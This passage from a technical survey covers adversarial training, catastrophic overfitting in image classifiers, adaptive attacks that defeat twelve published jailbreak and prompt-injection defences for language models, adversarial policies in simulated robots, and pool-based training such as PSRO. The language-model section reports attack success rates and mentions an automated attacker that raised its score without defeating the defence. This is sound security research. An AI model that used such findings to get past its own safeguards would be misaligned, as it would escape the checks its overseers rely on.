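In a made-up example, only one colour value matters and ε is 8. The loss is 0.1 for the original picture, rises to a peak of 4.1 when the value increases by 4, and falls back to 0.1 when it increases by 8. A loss of 0.1 means the classifier gives the correct label a probability of about 90%, and a loss of 4.1 means less than 2%. The gradient at the original picture is positive, so FGSM increases the value by the full 8 and passes the peak, reaching a point where the classifier is right again. PGD with steps of 2 reaches the peak in two steps.

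FGSM training can create such hills. Each update lowers the loss on the pictures FGSM has just produced, in which nearly every colour value has moved by exactly ε. Nothing in the training keeps the loss low for smaller changes. As the loss surface bends, the gradient at the original picture stops pointing towards damaging changes, and FGSM's changes become almost harmless. From then on, the classifier is in effect training on ordinary pictures. Its accuracy on them improves, but FGSM no longer produces pictures that expose the weakness, so training doesn't repair it.

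This is a form of *gradient masking*, which can happen without the developer intending it. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) defines gradient masking as any defence that works by making the gradient useless to attack algorithms.

Kurakin and colleagues had already found the gap in 2016. They trained a large classifier on ImageNet, a much bigger photograph collection, using a single-step attack that pushes each picture towards the label the classifier ranks least likely. At ε = 8, adversarial training raised accuracy against the same attack from 27.2% to 74.5%, but against a version that repeated the step, it raised accuracy only from 1.8% to 3.0%. Against a different multi-step attack, accuracy fell slightly, from 26.4% to 23.5%.

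When Kurakin and colleagues trained a classifier with FGSM, it scored 76.6% on unaltered pictures and between 86% and 89% on attacked ones. They called this effect *label leaking*. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its alteration, and they suggested that the classifier had learned to recognise the label from the alteration. The effect vanished when they used attacks that did not need the correct label, or attacks with many steps. But *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect without correct labels, and also that a small step along the gradient could lower the loss instead of raising it. If so, label leaking is closely related to gradient masking. Under either explanation, accuracy on these attacked pictures does not measure robustness.

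*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) reported that single-step training converges to a degenerate solution, in which the classifier learns to make the attack produce weak alterations instead of learning to withstand strong ones. Two tests exposed this. One used alterations computed on other, undefended classifiers, and the other added a small random step before the gradient step to escape the distorted region around the original picture.

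Tramèr and colleagues closed this loophole by adding images altered to fool several other classifiers to the training data. A classifier cannot weaken those alterations by distorting its own gradient. But the other classifiers don't learn either, so the remedy replaces one fixed source of attacks with several. The resulting classifiers resisted transferred attacks well, and one won the first round of a 2017 competition on defences. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that later researchers built better transferred attacks that reduced the classifiers' accuracy.

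### Catastrophic overfitting

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named the sudden form of this failure *catastrophic overfitting*. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers in several ways and tested each against a strong PGD attack with 50 steps and ten random restarts.

| Training attack | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original picture | 85.18% | 0.00% |
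| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The classifier in the first row was reasonably robust at first. Then, within a couple of passes through the training data, its accuracy under PGD fell to zero, though it still resisted FGSM. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a similar run in which accuracy under FGSM jumped at the moment of collapse, on both training and test pictures. The classifier has overfitted to the attack rather than to the pictures, so testing it on held-out pictures gives no warning if the test uses the training attack.

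The random start makes FGSM's alterations cover the space between zero and the limit ε, where the hill was in the made-up example. Wong and colleagues tested this explanation. When they used a step of 16/255, which pushes every value back to the limit whatever the starting point, the collapse returned. When they ran PGD against a collapsed classifier, the alterations it found tended to lie between zero and the limit, whereas against a robust classifier they lay mostly at the limit.

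FGSM training with a random start took 12 minutes, compared with 69 for PGD training, and it can also produce real robustness. Wong and colleagues tested small networks that read handwritten digits, using an exact verification method that proves for each picture whether any permitted alteration can fool the network. With ε at a tenth of the brightness scale, they could guarantee 96.8% accuracy after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training. These are true worst-case values, which are rarely available outside small games. So even a weak fixed procedure can be enough if its attacks cover the permitted alterations and the classifier doesn't learn to make it produce weak attacks. The guarantee covers only alterations within ε, though, and Kurakin and colleagues had found that training at a single value of ε gave robustness only at that value.

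### Causes and cures since 2025

Random starts made the collapse less common but did not eliminate it. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) tracked plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 through the collapse. Over 100 training batches, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between FGSM's direction and PGD's, which is 1 when they agree and 0 when they are unrelated, dropped from 0.82 to 0.00. Accuracy under a weak three-step attack rose to 86% after the collapse, so adding a few steps to the attack does not guarantee a reliable test.

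Researchers disagree about what moves the classifier into this state. Tramèr and colleagues describe masking as a minimum of the training loss, much like a best response to FGSM. Pan measured the training loss along a straight line between the collapsed network and a running average of its weights, which had stayed robust. The loss varied by no more than 7.5% and was no lower at the collapsed end, while accuracy under PGD-10 lost 69 to 77% of its value. Pan concludes that the weights drifted across a nearly flat region of the training loss, which did nothing to stop them. If so, Goodhart's law is only part of the explanation, because robustness can fall without improving the proxy if the proxy doesn't measure it. But Pan also accepts that drift under plain FGSM training has a persistent direction, which eventually carries the running average along too. Random drift would have no such direction,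 so some pull towards masking seems likely.

Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD-10, measured on validation images, falls more than 8 points below its best. Pan added this to a modified single-step method that had collapsed in two of four runs. With the reset, none of four runs collapsed, and accuracy averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks. The best multi-step method scored 50.49% but took about twice as long to train.

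With only four runs, a true collapse rate as high as 53% could still produce this result, as Pan notes. The timing of the reset also matters. With a threshold of 10 points instead of 8, one run reset an epoch later and finished at 7.94%. The reset does not rescue plain FGSM training either. One run of the underlying method collapsed on the test pictures while its validation accuracy under PGD-10 stayed high, so the attack used for monitoring can also miss a collapse.

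Other recent remedies change the attack or the loss. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that a few "abnormal" examples, whose loss falls after an FGSM step meant to raise it, appear before the collapse. Penalising them prevented the collapse in its experiments. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) adapts the shape of FGSM's step to the gradient instead of adding noise. This adds 2% overhead to plain FGSM training, and with a noisy start and an extra consistency term it reached 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) argues that earlier fixes mostly treat symptoms, and it likens the collapse to a *backdoor*, a hidden pattern that switches a model's behaviour. Researchers can now usually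 prevent the collapse on standard benchmarks, but they haven't agreed on its cause.

### Twelve defences for language models

Developers of language-model defences have often used a fixed list of attack texts as the opponent, which is easier to defend against than FGSM. The two main kinds of attack text are *jailbreaks*, in which the user tries to get forbidden help from the model, and *prompt injections*, in which someone else plants instructions in material that the model reads while working for the user, such as an email or a calendar entry.

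In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. Three add instructions to the model's prompt, three train the model on examples of attacks, four use a separate filter to detect attacks, and two rely on a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but in the re-test the rate exceeded 90% for most of the defences.

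Nasr and colleagues tested each defence with an attacker they expected to be effective against it. Some attackers were automated and used feedback from the defended system to improve their attempts. Others were people in a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

They tested seven of the defences against both a fixed attack and an automated adaptive one, using 80 cases from AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection against AI agents that do office tasks. The table gives attack success rates for two of the models they used.

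| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
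| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

With no added defence, GPT-5 Mini had a 0% attack success rate against the fixed attack but 75% against the adaptive one. Adding PIGuard lowered the adaptive rate to 49%, but a developer using the fixed test would have missed this improvement because they would have recorded 0% both before and after.

The other five defences did no better. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, but the adaptive attacker's rate was 96%. The adaptive attacker reached 98% against RPO, which optimises a protective prompt on known attacks, and 100% against Circuit Breakers, which trains the model to resist jailbreaks. StruQ and Data Sentinel failed in every case that Nasr and colleagues tried. A defence can therefore block most attacks in a fixed test set and still fail almost completely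 against an attacker who knows the defence.

They compare this with the image research, where training on precomputed or weak alterations also failed to generalise, and argue that only attacks optimised during training have produced meaningful robustness. Catastrophic overfitting shows that computing attacks during training is not enough, since FGSM does this too. A new attacker also got past the Data Sentinel detector every time, even though its developers had trained it with a *minimax* objective, which prepares a detector for the strongest attack that the training procedure can find.

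The fixed and adaptive rates in the table are not fully comparable. The fixed attack uses one prepared template, while the adaptive attack counts as successful if any of up to 800 queries works, so part of the difference comes from having more attempts. One attacker also learned to raise its automated score without defeating the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

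PIGuard resisted attacks better than the other filters, but it cut the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would keep its advantage if it were adjusted to block fewer harmless texts.

### Are the attackers realistic?

Nasr and colleagues tested defences using a research laboratory's computers and inside knowledge of each defence, which a real attacker may lack. They wanted to know whether each defence works, not how much computation it takes to break. Security researchers have long assumed that the attacker knows the system's design and has ample resources. A defence can legitimately rely on the amount of computation an attack needs, as encryption does, but in their view that amount has to exceed anything current technology can deliver, not just a day or so on a cluster of processors.

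A developer might reasonably accept a lower standard than the one in that reply, but many of the attacks took few queries. Across the combinations of model and defence on AgentDojo, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, counting only the cases where the attacker succeeded. Attackers often didn't need inside knowledge either. MELON depends on a hidden check, and on one model the automated attacker succeeded in 76% of cases without knowing about the check and 95% with full knowledge. The contestants did not know which defences they might be facing, but together they beat every challenge.

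The objection has more force for RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel. Nasr and colleagues trained a language model to attack these, with 32 sessions of five attempts for every test case, which took more resources. The automated attacker also received the confidence scores of some of the filters, which a deployed product might not reveal. Most of the defences on GPT-5 Mini held in a quarter to a half of the cases. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would break these as well, but did not test this.

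Some defences also make each attempt less likely to succeed, even if a persistent attacker eventually gets through. In one contest task with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. If attempts were independent and equally good, an attacker would need about 6 tries for an even chance of success without MELON and about 173 with it. A provider that suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests could benefit from that difference, but it offers much less protection if the attacker can practise on a private copy of the system. Not all defences have this effect. In a task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard and 9.3% without it.

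## Simulated robots: one trained adversary against many

The image and language-model defences in the previous section mostly trained against attacks that did not learn. Researchers have also trained simulated robots against an adversary that learns alongside them, and found that this can leave much the same weakness. Their experiments used small neural networks, some with only two layers of 64 units, so the figures may not carry over to larger systems.

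### An adversary that pushes

A robot controller usually learns in a simulator, since practice on a real robot is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. But the simulator never matches the real world exactly. The real floor may be more slippery, or the real leg heavier. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues treated every such mismatch as an unexpected force on the robot. Higher friction, for example, acts like a push on the foot against the direction of motion. A controller that withstands every push up to some strength should therefore cope with many differences between simulator and reality.

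Nobody can train on every possible push, so Pinto and colleagues had a second network learn which pushes do the most harm. At each time step t, both networks observe the robot's state s_t. The controller π chooses motor commands a_t, the adversary σ chooses forces f_t, and the simulator computes a reward r, for example for running forward. The aim is to find

max over π of [ min over σ of E Σ r(s_t, a_t, f_t) ].

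The expected sum is V(π, σ) from the first section, and the inner minimum is the worst-case value W(π) against adversaries that can only push. The adversary receives −r, which makes the game zero-sum. Training alternates between updating the controller a number of times with the adversary frozen and updating the adversary with the controller frozen. Pinto and colleagues trained the adversary too because they expected a controller to overfit to a fixed adversary.

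The designer decides where the adversary can push and how hard. The adversary could push only the foot of Hopper, a one-legged robot, but could push the torso and both feet of HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional runner with two legs. If the maximum force is zero, training is the same as it would be without an adversary. If the maximum is too high, no controller can succeed and learning becomes unstable.

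Pinto and colleagues adversarially trained 50 controllers per task, each from different random starting weights. On four of the five tasks, these controllers got a higher average reward than ones from ordinary training, even when nothing pushed them during the test. The fifth task, balancing a pole, was easy for both. The best adversarially trained controller got 7% more reward than the best ordinary one on HalfCheetah and 8% more on the two-legged Walker2d, but about 1% less on Swimmer and Hopper. The adversarially trained controllers also coped better with changes in mass and friction.

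In another test, Pinto and colleagues froze the finished controllers and trained new adversaries against them. Controllers that had trained with an adversary did better than those that had not. This shows that training with one adversary is better than training with none, but not how far a controller's reward falls when a new adversary replaces the one it trained with.

### Wind from one side

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, argue that a single learning adversary can fail to make a controller robust, and can even make it less so. They describe a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary blows wind at it from the north or the south. Some invented rewards make the problem concrete:

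| Controller | Wind from the north | Wind from the south | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leans north | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Leans south | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Walks carefully | 7 | 7 | 7 |

If the wind always comes from the north, the controller learns to lean north. An adversary that learns will then switch to the south, the controller will follow, and the two can keep cycling as the players in rock-paper-scissors did. Careful walking has the best worst-case result, but leaning into the wind works better when its direction is known. Careful walking becomes the best response when the wind is unpredictable and comes from each side in between 30% and 70% of the runs.

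A single adversary could create this uncertainty by choosing a side at random before each run and keeping to it. The usual adversary networks can't do this because they choose each push separately, either with no randomness or with random noise around one preferred value. If there is little noise, the controller can counteract the push. If there is a lot, the pushes roughly cancel out over time, so the controller never learns to handle a strong, steady wind from an unknown side.

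An adversary can also get stuck in a local optimum, because neural networks learn by small adjustments. An adversary that has learned to push the foot just as it lands may do less harm by pushing slightly earlier or later. It then keeps its timing, even if a push at a completely different point in the stride would topple the robot, and the controller gets better at handling that one push. The pair can settle in a *local equilibrium*, where neither gains from a small change but one of them could gain from a large one. The controller is then training against a nearly fixed opponent, even though the adversary is still being updated.

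A Hedge player avoids this problem by keeping a weight for every move, which these networks do not do.

### Several adversaries

Vinitsky and colleagues replaced the single adversary with a population of n adversaries, all learning. Each training run uses one of them, drawn at random with equal probability, and only that adversary learns from the run. The objective becomes

max over π of [ min over σ₁, …, σₙ of (1/n) Σ V(π, σᵢ) ].

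If the adversaries were perfect, each σᵢ would minimise V, so every term and their average would equal W(π), the same objective as before. Any benefit must therefore come from networks learning imperfectly. Several adversaries can settle on different pushes, which gives the controller a mixture that no single adversary could produce. If the controller overfits to one of them, another can gain by pushing differently. Vinitsky and colleagues relied on random starting weights and training noise to make the adversaries differ, and did not reward them for differing.

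They tested the method on Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Ant, a four-legged robot, with ten training runs per setting. Their adversaries altered the controller's motor commands by up to a quarter of the controller's maximum, rather than pushing on chosen body parts.

The first test was *cross-play*, in which a controller from one training run faces adversaries from another. Controllers trained with one adversary scored well against it but very badly against the adversary from any other run. Controllers trained with three adversaries did about as well against other runs' adversaries as against their own.

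Vinitsky and colleagues describe the single-adversary controllers as highly exploitable by new adversaries, and the low cross-play scores support this. The good scores of the three-adversary controllers are weaker evidence of robustness, because the test adversaries had never trained against those controllers. These adversaries may also have been less capable in general, since each had practised on only about a third of the runs. Vinitsky and colleagues recognised this second problem and looked for support in tests without an adversary.

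In these tests, they varied the friction of different body parts and of the floor, in eight combinations that they had not used to choose their training settings. The table gives the average reward over all eight tests and on the worst one.

| Robot and measure | No adversary | Domain randomisation | 1 adversary | 3 adversaries | 5 adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, all tests | 472 | 1,636 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
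| Hopper, worst test | 410 | 1,560 | 490 | 600 | 580 |
| Half-Cheetah, all tests | 5,592 | 3,656 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Half-Cheetah, worst test | 4,400 | 2,800 | 5,110 | 4,960 | 5,560 |
| Ant, all tests | 2,908 | 3,613 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |
| Ant, worst test | 130 | 700 | 420 | 210 | 160 |

Training against a population of adversaries improved average performance more reliably than worst-case performance. Going from one adversary to three raised Hopper's average reward by 75%, and using five raised Half-Cheetah's by 13%. On Ant, the size of the population made almost no difference to the average. But on three of the eight Hopper tests, controllers trained with three adversaries earned only about 600, compared with more than 2,000 on the other five. On Ant's worst test, training against a single adversary gave the highest reward of the three adversarial methods, though the results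 varied so much between runs that this could be chance.

Training with a single adversary sometimes made controllers worse than training with none. In a separate set of Hopper tests, which varied overall mass and friction, controllers trained with one adversary scored 1,094 on average, compared with 1,182 for those trained without one. This conflicts with the results of Pinto and colleagues. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that Pinto's method worked better because its designers carefully chose where the adversary could push.

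Vinitsky and colleagues tried up to 11 adversaries on Hopper, and performance peaked at three. They kept the total amount of training constant, so each adversary in a larger population had less practice, and the controller may have learned to exploit the undertrained ones. They did not test this explanation, and they say they lack a convincing theory of why populations help. The adversaries may together approximate a mixed strategy, or a larger group may be more likely to contain a strong one. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest giving a single adversary a source of randomness, so that it could choose a side before each run, and seeing whether the advantage of a population disappears.

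### Domain randomisation

*Domain randomisation* is a common alternative that needs no trained adversary. The designer picks a range for each uncertain property, such as mass or friction, and the simulator draws new values from these ranges for every run. The ranges do not change in response to the controller, so this amounts to training against a fixed adversary that uses a broad mixture of attacks.

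Domain randomization, which varies the simulator's mass and friction at random during training, did very well on Hopper and Ant. On Hopper, its average reward was only slightly higher than that of training against three adversaries, but its reward on the worst test was more than twice as high. The comparison favoured domain randomization because it drew mass and friction from the same ranges that Vinitsky and colleagues used to build the tests. The adversaries could only alter motor commands, and they may not be able to imitate a change in friction that way.

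On Half-Cheetah, domain randomisation did much worse than ordinary training, even under the conditions it had trained on. Its controller scored 3,864 on average there, compared with 5,659 for a controller trained without randomisation. It had learned to run well on very slippery surfaces but ran much worse on the others. Training on an average can allow this kind of trade, but a controller that perfectly maximised the average would have scored at least as high as the ordinary one. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore think that optimisation difficulties were partly to blame. When they changed the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5 times the normal value, domain randomisation became the most robust method. As in the example of the three attacks, a fixed mixture can produce a robust policy if the designer chooses it well.

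*Keep on Going* (2025) compares training against an adversary with domain randomisation on humanoid robots, using the same limits on the disturbances. Its adversary attacks only when the robot is in a vulnerable state. This adversary succeeded against controllers trained with domain randomisation, and training against it improved robustness more than domain randomisation did.

### Winning by falling over

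Self-play gives a learner more varied opponents than a single adversary does, particularly if the learner also plays old versions of its opponent. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested how robust the resulting policies are, using simulated players that OpenAI researchers had released. These players had trained in pairs, each against randomly chosen past versions of the other. The games included a penalty shootout, sumo wrestling, and You Shall Not Pass, in which a humanoid runner tries to get past a blocker.

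Gleave and colleagues froze each player, which they call the victim, and trained a new opponent to beat it. The opponent could observe the victim's behaviour but not its network weights. It trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the 680 to 1,360 million the victims had trained for.

In You Shall Not Pass, the original blocker won 47% of games against the runner, while the new adversary won 86% without ever standing up. It fell to the ground and lay in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. Blockers that moved at random or stayed still each won less than 1% of games, so the runner's unfamiliarity with such behaviour does not by itself explain the adversary's success.

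To find out what caused the falls, Gleave and colleagues hid the adversary's position from the runner, replacing it with a typical starting position. The blinded runner won 99% of games against the adversary but did worse against the original blocker, which now won 78% of games instead of 47%. The runner had learned to rely on the blocker's position, which helped against ordinary blockers but gave the adversary a way to disrupt its movements that no opponent in training had used.

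These results also show why a ranking of players can mislead. The ordinary runner does better than the blinded one against a normal blocker, but much worse against the adversary. Gleave and colleagues found that the best player depended on the opponent, as in rock-paper-scissors. One might expect otherwise of simulated football or wrestling, because in real sport professionals reliably beat amateurs.

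The attack worked better in some settings than in others. In sumo, a wrestler loses if it falls, so the adversary learned to kneel in a stable position. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against the other two victims the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less than ordinary opponents did. The attack was also weaker when four-legged robots replaced the humanoids. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an adversary with fewer joints has less influence over what the victim observes. *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, which reimplements the attack, reports a 71% win rate in You Shall Not Pass, again for an adversary that falls to the ground.

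### Fine-tuning against the adversary

An obvious fix is to train the runner further against the adversary that beat it. Gleave and colleagues did this in two ways, using either the adversary alone or a random choice between the adversary and the original blocker in each game. They kept the adversary frozen in both cases, then trained a new adversary against each retrained runner. The table shows how often the blocking side won.

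| Runner | Original blocker | First adversary | New adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 47–48% | 86–87% | – |
| Fine-tuned against the adversary alone | Won far more often than before | About 10% | At least as often as the first adversary had |
| Fine-tuned against both | 57% | About 10% | At least as often as the first adversary had |

Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the first adversary's wins, but the fine-tuned runner still lost most games to a new adversary trained to beat it. When the runner trained only against the first adversary, it became much worse against the original blocker. Training against both opponents prevented most of this decline, but the original blocker's win rate still rose by about nine points.

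The new adversaries won differently, by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) takes this as a sign that the repaired runners are meaningfully more robust, since confusing them no longer works. This is plausible for attacks that rely on confusion, and a human runner might also be vulnerable to tripping. But the adversaries' win rate did not fall, so by this measure the worst case had not improved. The new adversaries also beat the original runner, so it was already vulnerable to tripping before the repair.

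Gleave and colleagues hoped that repeating the process might eventually protect against a wider range of adversaries. But *Iterated adversarial training* reports that a program for the board game Go was still vulnerable to a newly trained attack after nine rounds.

### The cost of a larger population

Gleave and colleagues' other proposed remedy was to train against many opponents from the start. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, trained one main player against n opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. The opponents learned against a frozen copy of the main player, and then the main player learned against frozen copies of all of them. With one opponent, the method is self-play against a separate model trained alongside the main player.

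Vinitsky and colleagues divided a fixed amount of training among their adversaries, whereas Czempin and Gleave gave every opponent as much training as the main player. This avoids filling the population with undertrained opponents, but with n opponents the whole process takes n + 1 times as much training. They used two simpler games instead of the humanoids. For a harder test than cross-play, they trained five main players in each setting for 25 million steps, froze them, and trained three new attackers against each for up to 50 million steps.

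In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a light beam. Attackers needed fewer than 15 million training steps on average to start beating players trained by self-play, and almost twice as many to start beating players trained with 80 opponents. Training with 80 opponents took about 2 billion more steps than self-play, but attackers needed at most about 15 million more steps to start beating the resulting players. Each additional opponent also helped less as the population grew.

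The extra training delayed the attackers but did not stop them. Attackers trained for the full 50 million steps beat the population-trained players on average. Against self-play players, the attackers' average score began to fall after about 20 million steps, so by the end the self-play players looked more robust. Czempin and Gleave suspect that training an attacker against a self-play player is less stable. The self-play players also varied widely, and some were hard to exploit from the beginning.

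The method worked better in Simple Push. One player knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and the other has to infer it from the first player's movements. At first, the attack exposed no weakness in self-play players. Czempin and Gleave then let the players send each other tokens that had no effect on the game. The best policy would ignore the tokens, but they gave the attacker another way to confuse its victim. An attacker in the informed role then got almost twice the reward that the victim's self-play opponent had.

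Population training removed nearly all of this advantage when the attacker had trained for as long as the victim. Attackers with twice the victim's training gained only a modest advantage. Training against two opponents protected the victim as well as training against 16, so protection took three times as much training as the main player alone. Czempin and Gleave think the number of opponents needed depends more on how many broad strategies a game allows than on the size of the game. Laser Tag has more such strategies than Simple Push, which has only a few.

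Czempin and Gleave argue that a delay can still be useful. A developer who lets outsiders use a model only through an interface with usage limits can restrict how long an attacker practises, unless the attacker has a private copy. But they tested only one attack method, so better attackers might need less time.

### Recent robot experiments

Researchers still train controllers against a single adversary. *UACER* (2025) pairs one controller with one adversary that applies forces, and caps the force in each environment to keep the controller's learning from collapsing. *DiffFP* (2025), which develops a form of fictitious play for continuous control, notes that population methods often need more computation, are sensitive to how researchers tune the adversaries, and bring diminishing returns as the population grows.

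Some newer studies use tests closer to those of Gleave and colleagues than to cross-play. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains separate attackers for every controller it evaluates, using three methods that learn to distort what the controller observes. Its controllers have only two layers of 64 units, like those of Pinto and colleagues, and it reports that the evaluation takes substantial computation. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) tests its controllers against stronger adversaries than those in training, and reports better results than all the methods it was compared with.

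*An Adversarial Multi-Agent Pursuit Game for Locomotor Agility Pretraining* (2026) trains simulated robots to play tag in a *league*, a pool of competing players. The robots kept developing new movements, such as lunging, dodging and diving, although they were rewarded only for the game's outcome. But some of their stranger movements may exploit errors in how the simulator models physical contact. Adding players to the league would not correct these errors, because every player trains in the same simulator.

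## Laser tag and StarCraft II: building a pool of opponents

Training against several opponents helps only if they differ, and the robot experiments mostly left those differences to random starting weights. A developer can instead build a pool deliberately, adding each new player because it does well against the players already in it. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) developed a general method for this in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They also measured how much two agents that learn together can overfit to each other, which is the problem the method is meant to solve.

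### Swapping partners

In this version of laser tag, each player sees 17 squares ahead, ten to either side and two behind. A player who hits the other twice with the light beam scores a point, and the player who was hit returns to a starting place. In this form of self-play, the two players had separate networks and learned at the same time.

Lanctot and colleagues trained five pairs on a map, differing only in their random seeds. They then matched the first player from every run with the second player from every run and averaged the score over 100 games. This is a form of cross-play, and they call the result a *joint-policy correlation* matrix. On the map named small4, the two players' combined scores were:

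| First player | Second player from run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From run 1 | **23.0** | 2.9 | 18.5 | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| From run 2 | 12.2 | **18.2** | 11.3 | 0.8 | 8.2 |
| From run 3 | 18.2 | 2.3 | **20.0** | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| From run 4 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 4.1 | **20.5** | 4.7 |
| From run 5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 3.9 | **19.2** |

The bold entries are the scores of pairs that learned together. Most of the other pairs scored far lower, although players from runs 1 and 3 were almost interchangeable. If D is the average of the bold entries and O the average of the rest, the proportional loss is (D − O)/D, which is 71.7% on this map.

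| Map | Trained together | Swapped | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% |
| small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |

The published averages for small3 imply a loss of 61%, slightly less than the published figure. The loss grew as the maps got larger and the players saw a smaller part of them. It also varied between pairings. On small2, the second player from one run scored 30.6 with its own partner and between 3.7 and 11.0 with the other four, while many other swaps barely lowered the score.

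In two other games on similar maps, swapping barely mattered. The loss was 0.3% when the players collected apples and 2.2% when each had to reach a destination. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that players in these games don't need to coordinate, so they have little reason to learn each other's habits.

The matrix does not measure exploitability. A player loses no points when hit, so the game is not zero-sum, and a low combined score doesn't show which player would lose a match. The swapped partners also had not trained to exploit anyone. But their training differed only in the random seed, so a policy that fails with them has probably learned something very narrow.

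### Policy-space response oracles

The method that Lanctot and colleagues propose is called *policy-space response oracles*, or PSRO. An oracle here is any procedure that finds a good response to given opponents. PSRO works as follows:

1. Keep a pool of policies for each player, starting with a single policy that acts at random.
2. Play every policy in one pool against every policy in the other, and record the average payoffs in a table.
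3. Treat the table as a small game in which choosing a move means choosing a whole policy, and solve it for a mixture over each pool.
4. Train a new policy for each player against frozen opponents drawn from the other side's mixture.
5. Add the new policies to the pools and go back to step 2.

Step 4 trains a policy against a fixed adversary, so ordinary reinforcement learning can search for the best response. The new policy will often overfit to the mixture it trained against, but the next table will reflect its weaknesses, and the next mixture can exploit them.

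PSRO is a family of methods that differ in the mixture they use in step 3. Putting all the weight on the newest policy means training only against the latest version, which cycled in rock-paper-scissors. Putting equal weight on all earlier policies gives fictitious play. Using a Nash equilibrium of the table gives an older algorithm called *double oracle*.

Suppose a defender guards one of five sites each night and an attacker raids one. Sites 1 to 5 are worth 6, 3, 1, 1 and 1 points. If the attacker raids an unguarded site, it gains the site's value and the defender loses the same amount. The defender's pool starts with guarding site 1, and the attacker's with raiding site 1.

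In the first round, the only entry in the table is 0, because the raid fails. The attacker's best response to a guard at site 1 is to raid site 2, which is worth 3 points. Guarding site 1 is already the defender's best response to a raid there, so the defender adds nothing.

In the second round, the solution to the table is for the attacker always to raid site 2. The defender's best response is to guard site 2, while the attacker has nothing better to add. The attacker's gains are now:

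| | Raid site 1 | Raid site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guard site 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Guard site 2 | 6 | 0 |

In this table's equilibrium, the defender guards site 1 two thirds of the time and the attacker raids it one third of the time. Against this defender, raiding either site in the table earns the attacker an average of 2 points a night, while raiding one of the low-value sites earns only 1. Guarding a low-value site would raise the defender's average loss from 2 to 4. The mixture is therefore an equilibrium of the full game, although neither player ever tried the other three sites.

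If each side had responded only to the other's latest policy, the attacker would have moved to site 2, the defender would have followed, the attacker would have gone back to site 1, and the cycle would have repeated forever. PSRO begins with the same steps, but when the defender learns to guard site 2, PSRO's table still contains the raid on site 1.

### Convergence and cost

With exact best responses and an equilibrium solver, the procedure reaches equilibrium in any finite two-player zero-sum game, because each round either adds a new policy or finds no improvement, and there are only finitely many policies to add. If it stops early, when neither player's best response in the full game gains more than ε over the current mixtures, the exploitabilities of the two mixtures add up to at most 2ε, by the same subtraction as for two no-regret learners.

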